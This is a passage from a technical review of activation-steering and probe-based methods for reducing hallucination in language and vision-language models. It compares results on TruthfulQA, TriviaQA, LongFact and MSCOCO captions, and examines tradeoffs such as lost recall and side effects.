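Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known method of this kind in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly. The method has five steps:

1. They ran the model on questions followed by true or false answers, and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token.
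2. They trained a linear probe on each of the 1,024 heads to distinguish true answers from false ones.
3. They ranked the heads by the accuracy of their probes on held-out examples and kept the best 48.
4. For each of these heads, they calculated a direction θ, which points from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's output along θ.
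5. While the model wrote an answer, they shifted the output of each selected head at every token.

The shift is

x′ = x + ασθ

where x is the head's output and α sets the strength for all heads. Multiplying by σ suits the shift to each head. With α = 15, a head with σ = 0.2 moves by 3 units and a head with σ = 0.1 moves by 1.5. Li and colleagues also tried the probe's weights as the direction, but the difference of averages worked better, which agrees with what Sadeghi and Becker later found for truthfulness.

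They scored answers for both truth and informativeness, because a model that replies "I have no comment" to every question gives no false answers. Steering raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. It also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, with cross-entropy rising from 2.16 to 2.41. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.25 means that the geometric mean of p fell by about 22%.

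LLaMA-7B is now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the method and the test.

### Why misconceptions are a special case

One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A model's training data probably contains both the myth that they grow in your stomach and the correct answer that they pass through you, so steering only has to make the model favor the correct answer.

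Unlike a misconception, an invented name may have no competing true answer for steering to favour. The Halvard Medal in Text A does not exist, so the model's training text contained nothing about it, and may have contained nothing about Solvang's awards. If she never won anything, the right correction is to leave the sentence out, and true answers to misconception questions are not examples of doing that.

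A vector learned from TruthfulQA may also encode a tendency that helps only on that benchmark. Many of the benchmark's true answers contradict a popular belief, for example about watermelon seeds, so a model can score better by becoming more sceptical. That scepticism would not help it recall facts such as where a botanist was born.

### Vectors from paired answers

Contrastive activation addition builds its vector from pairs of responses to the same question. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, with hallucination as one of the behaviours they tested. Each question has two possible answers, labelled A and B, and only one of them shows the behaviour. They run the model on the question with each letter in turn and record the hidden state at the letter. With n pairs, the vector is

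v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the hidden state for the answer that shows the behaviour in pair i, and hᵢ⁻ is the state for the other answer. Subtracting a multiple of v from the hidden states after the user's message should then reduce the behaviour.

Pairing removes much of what is specific to each question. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, where the first relates to hallucination in general and the second to the particular subject. If the differences for two pairs are (2, 3) and (2, −3), their average is (2, 0). Averaging keeps what the pairs share and cancels the subject-specific part, which is why the vector can apply to new questions.

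The choice of pairs determines what the vector represents. Pairing a false answer such as "Bergen" with the correct one, "Trondheim", may produce a vector that separates wrong answers from right ones. Pairing it with "I don't know where she was born" will produce a vector that largely represents the difference between answering and declining, and subtracting that vector will produce refusals. Researchers may call either one a hallucination vector.

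In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the creation of such pairs for character traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They defined hallucination as making up facts about unfamiliar topics instead of admitting uncertainty. From that description, a language model wrote a set of questions, a scoring guide, and system prompts that either encouraged or discouraged the trait. The model under study then answered the questions with both kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded responses that didn't follow their prompt, then computed the persona vector as the difference between the average hidden states over the two sets of responses.

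A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. It was given the question and the response, but no search results to check the response against. It can recognise an answer that confidently describes something nonexistent, especially if the question is about an obvious invention, but it can't reliably detect a wrong birthplace in a plausible biography. A low score therefore means that the response doesn't look made up, which is weaker evidence against fabrication than a low entity hallucination rate.

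Subtracting the vector during generation lowered the trait score in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but strong steering also reduced accuracy on MMLU. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell less if they added the vector during further training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already pushed the model towards the trait, training changed the weights less in that direction. This method protects a model against becoming worse when it trains on flawed data, but does not aim to correct the errors it already makes.

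### Errors about things the model knows

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examines whether steering needs stored knowledge. It sorts a model's errors by whether the model could answer the question correctly under other conditions. The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on short questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

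Each model answered every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. Simhi and colleagues treated an answer as known if all six attempts were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. Few questions got a mix of right and wrong answers. For Llama, 66.0% of the TriviaQA answers and 30.8% of the Natural Questions answers counted as known.

They then repeated the known questions with different instructions, such as a polite request for help or a demand for accuracy. The models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama had consistently answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

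The steering method was close to Inference-Time Intervention. Simhi and colleagues selected the 48 attention heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and shifted them by a multiple of the difference between their averages for right and wrong answers. They made separate vectors for known and unknown errors. The table gives the results for prompts meant to resemble real use. The last column shows the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct with the vector for known errors.

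| Model and questions | Unknown errors corrected | Known errors corrected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 4.7% | 21.2% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 15.8% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 6.3% | 18.5% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 3.9% | 13.4% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 5.4% | 19.0% | 93.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 5.3% | 23.2% | 95.9% |

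Steering was roughly three to four times as likely to correct an error when the model knew the right answer as when it didn't. Even when the model knew the answer, steering left at least three-quarters of the errors uncorrected.

Steering corrected some of the unknown errors partly because the sorting is imperfect. A model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it in six attempts, as Simhi and colleagues acknowledge. They also required an exact match with the reference answer, and when they checked 40 supposed errors by hand, one was essentially correct. Lucky guesses may account for some of the other corrections.

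The higher rate for known errors also has another possible explanation. Changing the instructions was enough to turn these answers from right to wrong, so the model may have been nearly undecided, and almost any disturbance might have made some of them right again. Raj's control, a random vector with an equally large effect on the model's predictions, would test this.

Given this distinction, researchers could sort the errors in Text A before steering. They could ask the model six times where Solvang was born and when she took her doctorate. If it always answered "Trondheim" but never gave 1950, the birthplace would be a good candidate for steering and the date a poor one. They could test the Halvard Medal by asking which awards she won, but the question that an invented detail answers often has no true answer.

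### The effect on every question

A system in use would not know which answers were wrong, so it might steer all of them. On the TriviaQA questions that Llama knows, this could spoil more answers than it corrects. Llama knows about 66 of every 100 questions and, with the realistic prompts, gets about 3.4 of these wrong and 62.6 right. The vector for known errors corrects 15.8% of the wrong answers, or about 0.5, and spoils 3.0% of the right ones, or about 1.9.

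Steering all the known questions therefore loses more correct answers than it gains. The gains would equal the losses only if the model got about 16% of these questions wrong, three times the actual rate. The vector might also correct some of the 31 or so unknown answers. At the 4.9% rate of the vector designed for them, it would add 1.5 correct answers, which would hardly change the total.

The target is also small, since only about a tenth of Llama's errors on TriviaQA (3.4 of 34) are known errors by this definition. For most of its errors, the model never learned the answer or can't produce it at all. The share of known errors is probably higher for a more knowledgeable model. It may also be higher in biographies, where an early mistake can lead the model to get details wrong that it would get right if asked separately, but HACK tested only answers a few tokens long.

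Steering only the answers that are likely to be wrong would improve the balance, but the model's own confidence is an unreliable guide to which answers those are. Between 9% and 43% of known errors came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Probes worked better than confidence scores on these errors, although Simhi and colleagues used them to withhold answers, not to decide when to steer.

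Where the vector is added also matters greatly. In a preliminary test on Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues compared four parts of Llama's network. Each percentage they reported appears to be based on only 84 examples.

| Part of the network and strength | Known errors corrected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Selected attention heads, α = 5 | 13.1% | 97.6% |
| Selected attention heads, α = 10 | 28.6% | 89.6% |
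| Whole attention layers, α = 5 | 15.5% | 92.9% |
| Feed-forward layers, α = 5 | 32.1% | 84.5% |
| Residual stream, α = 5 | 0% | 0% |

The residual stream is the main hidden state that each layer reads and adds to. Steering it in five layers made every correct answer wrong and corrected no errors. Among the other settings, those that corrected more errors generally made more correct answers wrong, and Simhi and colleagues chose the one that lost the fewest correct answers.

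### Seven models without a correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues had a completely negative result in the study that compared probes with answer probabilities. For each of their seven models, they calculated the difference between the average hidden states for hallucinated and correct TriviaQA answers. They added this difference to the residual stream at the layer where the probe worked best, only at the position just before the answer's first token. They tried six nonzero strengths, from −3 to 3 standard deviations.

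None of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength corrected any hallucinated answers. Steering the final layer instead didn't help, and neither did sampling answers instead of using greedy decoding.

The count of 42 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Negative and positive strengths push in opposite directions, so in each model only three of the six moved the hidden state towards the average for correct answers. The models are also small or old. The smallest, a version of GPT-2, answered 13% of the questions correctly, and only one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained to follow instructions. In Pythia-410M, the best probe layer was the embedding layer, which comes before any processing by the network. Roy and colleagues suspect this may be an error in their method.

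The result is also surprisingly extreme. Based on the accuracies in the paper's table, the seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total. If all of these were steered at six strengths, that made more than 14,000 new answers, none of which was right. Sampling alone would usually turn a few wrong answers into right ones.

Such a result could occur because the vector was too weak to change the answers, or so strong that it ruined them, as steering the residual stream did in HACK. Roy and colleagues report how many errors steering corrected but not how many correct answers stayed correct, which would distinguish these explanations.

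### Whether missing knowledge explains the difference

HACK suggests a possible reason why Inference-Time Intervention succeeded and Roy and colleagues' steering failed. TruthfulQA covers things that a model has probably read the truth about, while TriviaQA covers obscure facts, many of which a small model hasn't learned. If most of the errors in Roy and colleagues' study occurred because the model didn't know the answer, steering had little knowledge to bring out.

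This can explain a low correction rate but not a rate of zero. Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 of its 500 questions wrong. Even if the correct answers to all of these were unknown to the model, correcting them at the 5% rate from HACK would have produced about nine right answers. HACK also tested models of a similar size on TriviaQA questions.

The form of the intervention probably matters more. Simhi and colleagues shifted 48 selected heads and rejected the residual stream after it failed in their test. Roy and colleagues changed the residual stream at a single position, and they limit their conclusion to the simple form of steering they used. To separate the two explanations, researchers could sort one model's errors by knowledge and then apply both interventions to the same questions.

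Successfully steering a model to refuse questions doesn't show whether steering can also make it give an answer it has stored, because a model can decline a question without knowing the answer.

### Side effects

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of the benchmark SteeringControl, compared five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One was contrastive activation addition. Two others also used a difference of averages, but removed or reset the hidden state's component along it instead of adding it. The last two used the main direction in which the hidden states vary. Besides the behaviour being steered, *SteeringSafety* measured reasoning, bias, flattery, moral judgement, political views and compliance with harmful requests.

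Their measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, if a model avoids hallucination on 60% of prompts and steering raises this to 70%, the effectiveness is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. The measure of side effects is the root mean square of the changes on all the other tests, so a 10-point rise on one and a 10-point fall on another do not cancel out.

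Hallucination was hard to steer. Siu and colleagues tested two kinds separately: answers that conflict with a supplied text, and wrong answers to Wikipedia-based questions asked without a text. The second kind is closer to the errors in a biography. Contrastive activation addition and one of the variation-based methods raised Llama's score on the second kind by roughly 50% relative to its starting level, but no method improved Gemma's or Qwen's score much. Averaged over both kinds, four of the five methods made Gemma's hallucinations slightly or substantially worse. The score is the percentage of prompts without a hallucination, so if refusals count as successes, part of Llama's gain could come from answering fewer questions.

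The side effects differed between models as much as the benefits did. Steering against hallucination moved political views by up to 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another, relative to the unsteered model. Of the two methods that improved Llama's Wikipedia answers, the variation-based method also made Llama more faithful to a supplied text, while contrastive activation addition made it less faithful.

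Reasoning, by contrast, changed by less than 2% on average whichever behaviour was steered. Developers often check a steering vector with general tests of reasoning or knowledge, but these results suggest that those tests would miss most of the side effects.

Siu and colleagues also tried conditional steering, which adds the vector only if the prompt's hidden states are similar enough to a reference vector. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective setting and added only minor side effects on average. With Llama, however, conditional steering to make the model more faithful to supplied texts also made it comply with more harmful requests, agree with more toxic statements and do worse on moral questions. Conditional steering still uses the same fixed vector for every prompt that meets the condition.

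### Steering that adapts to each answer

*TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a new vector for every input, in diffusion language models. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all the missing tokens at once, rather than from left to right. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, blanks out the rest and predicts those again, so it has a complete draft of the answer at every step.

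TRACESTEER uses the previous draft to decide how to steer the next one:

H′ = H + γΔH

Here H contains the hidden states for all positions in the answer. A small network calculates the steering vectors, ΔH, by comparing H with the hidden states of the previous draft. A second network sets the strength γ, between 0 and 1, from the number of steps completed and the model's average uncertainty about the blanks. Zhang and colleagues trained both networks on questions with factual answers, with a penalty for large steering vectors, and left the language model's weights unchanged.

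The table gives their TruthfulQA results for LLaDA-8B. The first column is the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. A language model judged whether the freely written answers were true and informative.

| Version | Multiple choice | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 22.1% | 49.2% | 82.0% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 23.8% | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| TRACESTEER | 43.4% | 57.4% | 89.3% |
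| TRACESTEER with a fixed strength | 41.0% | 45.9% | 83.6% |
| TRACESTEER without the size penalty | 36.9% | 11.5% | 10.7% |

These percentages fit a test set of 122 questions. If that is its size, true answers rose from 60 to 70, which could be partly luck. Correct multiple-choice answers rose from 27 to 53, which chance is unlikely to explain. The answers also became more informative, so the model didn't improve by saying less.

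The last two rows show how misleading multiple-choice scores can be. Without the size penalty, the model chose the right option far more often than the unsteered model did, but only about one in nine of its written answers was true. With a fixed strength, it also did much better than the unsteered model on multiple choice but slightly worse on written answers. Both versions would have looked like successes if only multiple-choice results had been reported.

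TRACESTEER makes it hard to tell whether a model is using knowledge it already had or knowledge it gained in training, because the method's trained networks can learn some facts from the target answers, or learn what kind of answer scores well on a question set. Another of Zhang and colleagues' results makes this a serious possibility. With TRACESTEER, LLaDA-8B's score on MMLU rose from 63.9% to 95.1%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, scored about 71% in the tests of Obeso and colleagues. It is hard to believe that an 8-billion-parameter model already had the knowledge to score 95%. Showing LLaDA a few worked examples raised its score to 85.2%, so much of the gain probably came from learning the format, from easy questions in a small sample, or from both.

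Zhang and colleagues also trained the steering networks on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on MMLU and four other question sets. The model improved on all five, so at least part of what the networks learned was not specific to the training questions. But training them still requires factual answers, which are expensive to collect in specialised fields. The method also has to examine a full draft at each step. A model that writes Solvang's biography from left to right has only the words it has written so far when it reaches "was born in".

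## Interventions tested on long text and image descriptions

Steering has many more chances to help or do harm when a model writes a biography than when it gives a one-word answer, because the model computes hundreds of hidden states in sequence, and each depends on what it has already written. Much of the evidence about steering text of this length comes from vision-language models, which write text about an image. These models turn the image into a series of vectors, combine them with the vectors for the user's words, and then write one token at a time like any other language model.

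### What changes over hundreds of tokens

When steering adds a vector at every new token, the changes accumulate. At the 200th token, the later layers receive an altered state and also draw on the altered states of earlier tokens. Earlier steering may also have changed the wording, so the model is continuing a text it would not otherwise have written. A steering strength that works for the first sentence may be too high by the fifth.

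In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL describe 100 photographs with and without VTI, an earlier method that adds fixed vectors at every layer. The table shows the share of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the photograph.

| Maximum caption length | Unsteered | VTI |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 14% | 9% |
| 128 tokens | 28% | 24% |
| 512 tokens | 31% | 35% |

Each percentage point represents one caption, so the rise from 31% to 35% could easily be chance. Another method scores 29% in one of the paper's tables and 32% in another at the same limit. But the results at 512 tokens show no sign of the advantage VTI had in short captions. VTI also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a general test of answering questions about images, from 70.2 to 56.4.

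A small push at every token can also change when the model stops. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, measured this with the special token that ends a text. At each position they calculated

margin = (highest score of any other token) − (score of the end token)

With greedy decoding, the model stops when the margin falls below zero. LLaVA-1.5 was given the same fixed captions with and without VTI, so that differences in wording could not affect the comparison, and VTI consistently lowered the margin. Small increases in the chance of stopping add up over many sentences. A model with a 10% chance of stopping after each sentence would write ten sentences on average, while one with a 15% chance would write fewer than seven.

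VTI reduced the average length of LLaVA-1.5's captions from 98.7 to 80.3, so it prevented some errors simply by making the captions shorter. Nullu, a method that removes directions associated with hallucination, barely changed the length but made the model use rare words more often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could make the text too specific and increase the risk of hallucination.

Strong steering can stop the model from writing usable text. With one of the vectors that Wu and colleagues tried, the hallucination score fell to zero because the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing, so its output contained no false objects. With a second vector, LLaVA-1.5 began a normal description of a ribbon-cutting ceremony and then wrote "until" over and over. At a high strength, the same vector reduced the model's description of a girl playing tennis to "image.jpg".

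A fixed vector also acts on words that have nothing wrong with them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, measured how much each token in a caption depends on the image:

Δ = ln p(token, given the image and the text so far) − ln p(token, given only the text so far)

If "dog" has a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.05 without it, Δ is about 2.5. If "the" has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, Δ is about 0.02. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, Δ was close to zero for most tokens, and a small share of tokens accounted for much of the image's total influence.

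They then applied the same steering direction in two ways. The first used a constant strength throughout, which changed the probabilities of many correct or unimportant tokens. The second used human annotations to steer strongly at false objects and other object words, and weakly elsewhere, which concentrated the effect on the object words. The second approach requires knowing in advance where the errors are, so it is a diagnostic test and not a usable method.

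The same imbalance can weaken the vector. Suppose a tenth of the tokens carry a useful difference, v, between the model's states with and without the image, and the rest carry only random noise. The average over all tokens is 0.1v. Multiplying it by ten restores its size but also amplifies the noise, so the variance is ten times that of an average over only the useful tokens.

Text A has a similar imbalance, with 5 false entities in about 250 words, and a fixed vector would push on all the other words as well. Once the text says that Solvang was born in Bergen, the model may also invent a school for her there. Steering the later tokens leaves "Bergen" in the text, where it can still affect what the model generates.

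### Making the model revise its claims

Few studies, if any, have steered a model through whole biographies or LongFact answers and counted both the false and the supported entities. *Features as Rewards*, by researchers at the company Goodfire, is a useful comparison because it tests answers with about 64 entities each. It doesn't use steering. The researchers retrained Gemma 3 12B to revise doubtful claims, using probes to find the claims and grade the revisions:

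1. The model answers a LongFact++ question. One probe locates the entities, and another estimates the probability that each is hallucinated.
2. If the estimate is 0.7 or higher, the model receives a separate request to maintain, correct or retract the entity, and writes a short passage doing so.
3. During training, two more probes score the corrections and retractions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely. These probes use the hidden states of the original model, which stays fixed, so that the retrained model cannot raise its score by changing its own hidden states.
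4. In the main test, the model writes 32 versions of each passage. The system picks the most common action and then the highest-scoring passage that takes it. It adds the passage to the answer, and the model continues from there.

The false claim stays in the text, and the revision comes after it. One answer about a court case mentions a raid on a logging operation, followed by "...actually, let me check that" and a correction that there was no such raid.

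Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to label the entities in answers to 999 test questions. The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, which the table breaks down using averages over three runs.

| Version | False entities per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Retrained model, no revisions added | 15.8 | 10 |
| Retrained model, revisions left in the answer | 9.6 | 35 |
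| After adjusting for the effect of each revision | 7.4 | 13 |

The last row is an adjusted figure. The answers still contain 9.6 false entities on average, but the model corrects or retracts about 3.1 of them. Subtracting these and adding the 0.9 true entities that the model wrongly revised gives 7.4.

The largest part, 35 points, comes from the effect of the revisions on the text that follows them. Even poor revisions have this effect. When the original, untrained model wrote them, only about a fifth resolved the error, yet false entities fell from 17.5 to 13.0 per answer. The model may simply write more cautiously after doubts interrupt its text. An instruction to be cautious could have a similar effect, and inserting interruptions at random places would show how much of the reduction depends on finding the real errors.

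### Retractions and supported content

In the 58% reduction, retractions count as much as corrections. Of the false entities that the probes caught, the retrained model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%. It left the other 42% unresolved or revised them incorrectly. If retractions didn't count, revisions would contribute about 1.5 points instead of 13, and the total reduction would be about 47%.

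Giving a retraction some credit is reasonable, because a reader who learns that the Halvard Medal may not exist is less likely to repeat the claim. But the reader still doesn't learn from a retraction which award, if any, Solvang won. Training therefore capped the reward at 0.65 for a retraction and 0.95 for a correction.

The researchers counted all entities but did not report the supported ones separately for the final system. The total fell from 63.6 to 59.1 per answer, while the number not judged false rose from 46.0 to 49.5, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from saying less. However, both of the latter figures include entities that Gemini could neither confirm nor refute, which Obeso and colleagues would have counted as hallucinated. In the answers used to train the probes, 11.6% of entities were of this kind, 65.5% were supported and 22.9% were false. Some of the 49.5 may also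 be in the revisions themselves, and the totals don't show whether the original true entities remained.

False alarms caused a definite loss of true content. The probes wrongly flagged about 0.9 entities per answer, and the retrained model almost never defended them. Before training, it had defended 29% to 44% of wrongly flagged entities, depending on the run. It changed because passages that maintained a claim received no reward. The final system resolved about 3.5 false entities for every true one it wrongly revised.

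In about 3% of answers, a wrong revision near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. In one example, the model was discussing *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* when it said it had never heard of the case. It then kept making statements about the case and immediately retracting them. The model's unjustified doubt affected the later text in the same way that a false birthplace leads to a false school.

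Other side effects appear small. On ten standard tests, the largest loss was two points on MMLU. In a blind comparison judged by Gemini, the retrained model's answers won 50.9% of the time, but those answers contained no revisions. Users of the full system would see about six interruptions per answer, and the comparison did not test whether they would accept this.

The system still has one clear advantage over a fixed steering vector: it looks for likely errors before acting. When the probes monitored answers with revisions included, 85% of their flags were correct and they found 56% of the false entities. Both figures depend on labels from Gemini, which also labeled the probes' training data.

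### False and missing objects in captions

Image descriptions make it easier to measure what an intervention removes. For a photograph, people can list the objects that are there, and a program can then count false objects in a caption as well as real ones that it leaves out. The usual source is MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The two scores of CHAIR, the metric mentioned earlier, are

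CHAIR per object = false object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one false object / all captions

Researchers often report them alongside

object recall = real objects mentioned / real objects in the image

Suppose a photograph shows a dog, a person, a bench, a ball and a bicycle. A caption that mentions the dog, the person, the bench and a car has a CHAIR score per object of 1/4 and a recall of 3/5. A caption that mentions only the dog and the bench has no false objects, but its recall is 2/5.

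CHAIR per object is similar to the entity hallucination rate. Object recall differs from retention because it compares the caption with everything labelled in the image, not with the original model's output, so a caption can score higher by mentioning a real object that the original output missed. The program checks only for objects on a fixed list, so it misses most other errors, such as giving the dog the wrong colour. If the annotators overlooked a real object, mentioning it counts as an error.

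### Six methods compared

Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* to check whether methods for reducing hallucination make models more accurate or only more cautious. They tested six methods on three 7-billion-parameter models, using 500 MSCOCO photographs and the settings the methods' developers published.

Two of the six methods change hidden states directly. CEI adds a vector at the tenth layer, with a strength that depends on the model's probability distribution over the next token. AFTER shifts the outputs of 64 attention heads. Of the other four, VCD and M3ID compare the model's predictions with those it makes when the image is degraded or has less influence, and AGLA and CAAC change how the model uses different parts of the image. The comparison includes some of the team's own work, as Fazli is also the lead author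 of the papers that introduced CEI and CAAC.

For LLaVA-NeXT, versions with fewer captions containing errors also tended to mention fewer of the real objects. Across the six methods and the unmodified model, the correlation between CHAIR per caption and object recall was 0.73. This correlation is uncertain because it comes from only seven data points, but the paper's results for the other two models give similar correlations of about 0.90 and 0.79.

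Part of this relationship is automatic, because captions that mention more objects have more chances to include an error. CHAIR per object avoids most of this problem, and its correlation with recall for LLaVA-NeXT is lower, at about 0.58.

The next table shows the two steering methods. The last column estimates the number of false objects for every 100 real objects in the photographs, assuming that captions repeat true and false objects equally often:

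false objects = recall × CHAIR per object / (1 − CHAIR per object)

| Model and method | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | Recall | Length in tokens | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, unsteered | 33.0% | 9.1% | 64.7% | 173 | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, CEI | 30.6% | 9.8% | 64.5% | 140 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, AFTER | 25.8% | 9.3% | 62.9% | 216 | 6.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, unsteered | 46.6% | 14.8% | 79.6% | 88 | 13.8 |
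| LLaVA-1.5, CEI | 31.0% | 9.5% | 68.6% | 75 | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AFTER | 39.6% | 10.5% | 76.5% | 97 | 9.0 |
| InstructBLIP, unsteered | 50.8% | 15.9% | 75.7% | 102 | 14.3 |
| InstructBLIP, CEI | 30.4% | 8.0% | 69.2% | 103 | 6.0 |
| InstructBLIP, AFTER | 30.6% | 7.6% | 69.4% | 98 | 5.7 |

On LLaVA-NeXT, both methods reduced the share of captions with an error but did not make individual mentions more reliable. AFTER made captions longer, but they covered slightly fewer real objects.

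The results are more favourable for the other two models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. With CEI, InstructBLIP's captions had about 8.3 fewer false objects and 6.5 fewer true ones for every 100 real objects. This is worthwhile if the harm from a false object is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of a true one. The threshold for AFTER is similar on both models, but for CEI on LLaVA-1.5 it is about 1.7. Fazli and colleagues call this pattern "risk suppression" because the models avoid errors by making fewer claims. The term fits the drop in recall but understates these two models' gain in accuracy.

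No method clearly improved both measures. CAAC and AFTER came closest. CAAC lowered CHAIR per caption by 3 points on LLaVA-NeXT and raised recall by 0.1. With LLaVA-1.5 on a second set of images, AMBER, AFTER lowered the main hallucination score from 31.3 to 30.3 and raised the share of real objects mentioned from 48.7% to 51.4%. But AFTER relies on a small network trained on AMBER, which may have given it an advantage. VCD and M3ID are meant to reduce hallucination, but they raised CHAIR per caption in all three models. They might have done better if tuned for each model.

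Fazli and colleagues also tested the methods on MMSTAR, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that require looking at an image. No method improved the overall score on more than one of the three models. AFTER raised InstructBLIP's score for general perception by 7.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 4.4. Each category has only 250 questions, so a change of a few points may be due to chance. CEI lowered InstructBLIP's overall score from 32.0% to 28.3%, which is less likely to be chance because that score covers all 1,500 questions.

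### REVIS: steering only when the risk is high

Developers of newer methods argue that the loss of content comes from imprecise vectors and from steering too often. REVIS, by Wu and colleagues, addresses both problems. It first estimates the image's contribution by averaging the difference between the model's hidden states with and without the image for the same true caption. The resulting vector can also contain a tendency to guess, so they calculate a second vector for that tendency. To do this, they give the model no image and compare its hidden states for a caption with invented objects and for a refusal such as "I don't see any image here."

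They then remove the part of the first vector that points along the second:

v = v_image − [(v_image · v_guess) / ‖v_guess‖²] v_guess

For example, if v_image = (3, 1) and v_guess = (0, 2), the component of v_image along v_guess is (0, 1), and removing it leaves v = (3, 0). Adding v then has no direct effect along the guessing direction.

REVIS adds this vector at only one layer, and only when the hidden state points far enough away from it. For Qwen2.5-VL, the threshold is the 80th percentile of scores measured on correct answers, so about a fifth of those answers would also have triggered steering. The method is therefore more selective than constant steering, but it still steers some tokens that don't need correction.

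Removing the threshold caused LLaVA-1.5 to fall into the endless repetition described above and raised LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIR per caption from 26% to 34%. Removing it made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-VL.

With the threshold, CHAIR per caption fell from 54% to 30% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 31% to 25% in Qwen2.5-VL. But Qwen2.5-VL's score per object went from 8.1% to 8.2%, so object mentions were no more reliable on average. Either the steered captions mentioned fewer objects, or the false mentions were concentrated in fewer captions. Wu and colleagues don't report the captions' object recall or length, which could distinguish these explanations. InternVL3.5's results are more convincing because both scores fell, from 30% to 23% per caption and from 9.1% to 5.7% per object.

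The REVIS paper does report a different kind of recall, using a test that asks whether a particular object is in the image. With REVIS, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 86.4% of the objects that were there, up from 79.7%. This shows that REVIS did not simply make the model answer "no" more often. However, a model can recognise an object when asked about it and still leave it out of a description.

The caption test is also small. Wu and colleagues tried six strengths on Qwen2.5-VL, and CHAIR per caption ranged from 25% to 30% with no clear trend. The main result, a fall of about 6 captions in 100, uses the strength with the lowest score. The average score over all six strengths was 27.7%, which would make the fall about 3 in 100.

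The method preserved general ability much better than VTI did. Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score rose from 70.2 to 72.2, although LLaVA-1.5's fell from 35.9 to 33.5. The paper's example of successful steering still shows some damage to the writing. The steered LLaVA-1.5 describes the ribbon-cutting ceremony coherently, but it mentions three times in a few sentences that people are wearing ties.

### MESA: keeping the rest of the text unchanged

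Zhang and colleagues, who studied early stopping, designed MESA to find a vector that affects hallucination and little else. Earlier methods often compare a normal image with a blurred or masked one. Blurring may encourage hallucination, but it can also change the length and style of the caption, so the resulting vector combines all these effects.

MESA instead trains a small network to disturb the image's vectors. One part of the training objective makes the model's predictions resemble those it gives for degraded images. The other part keeps the probabilities of less likely tokens close to their original values but doesn't constrain the five most likely tokens. The steering vector is the main direction in which the undisturbed hidden states differ from the disturbed ones. MESA adds it at every layer for each token the model generates.

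Unlike Wu and colleagues, they report both recall and length. The table shows results for 1,000 MSCOCO photographs, with false objects estimated as before.

| Model and method | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | Recall | Average length | False objects per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unsteered | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 | 10.2 |
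| LLaVA-1.5, MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen-VL, unsteered | 38.7% | 14.3% | 72.7% | 82.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen-VL, VTI | 31.4% | 9.3% | 72.3% | 70.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-VL, MESA | 29.0% | 8.2% | 72.7% | 83.7 | 6.5 |

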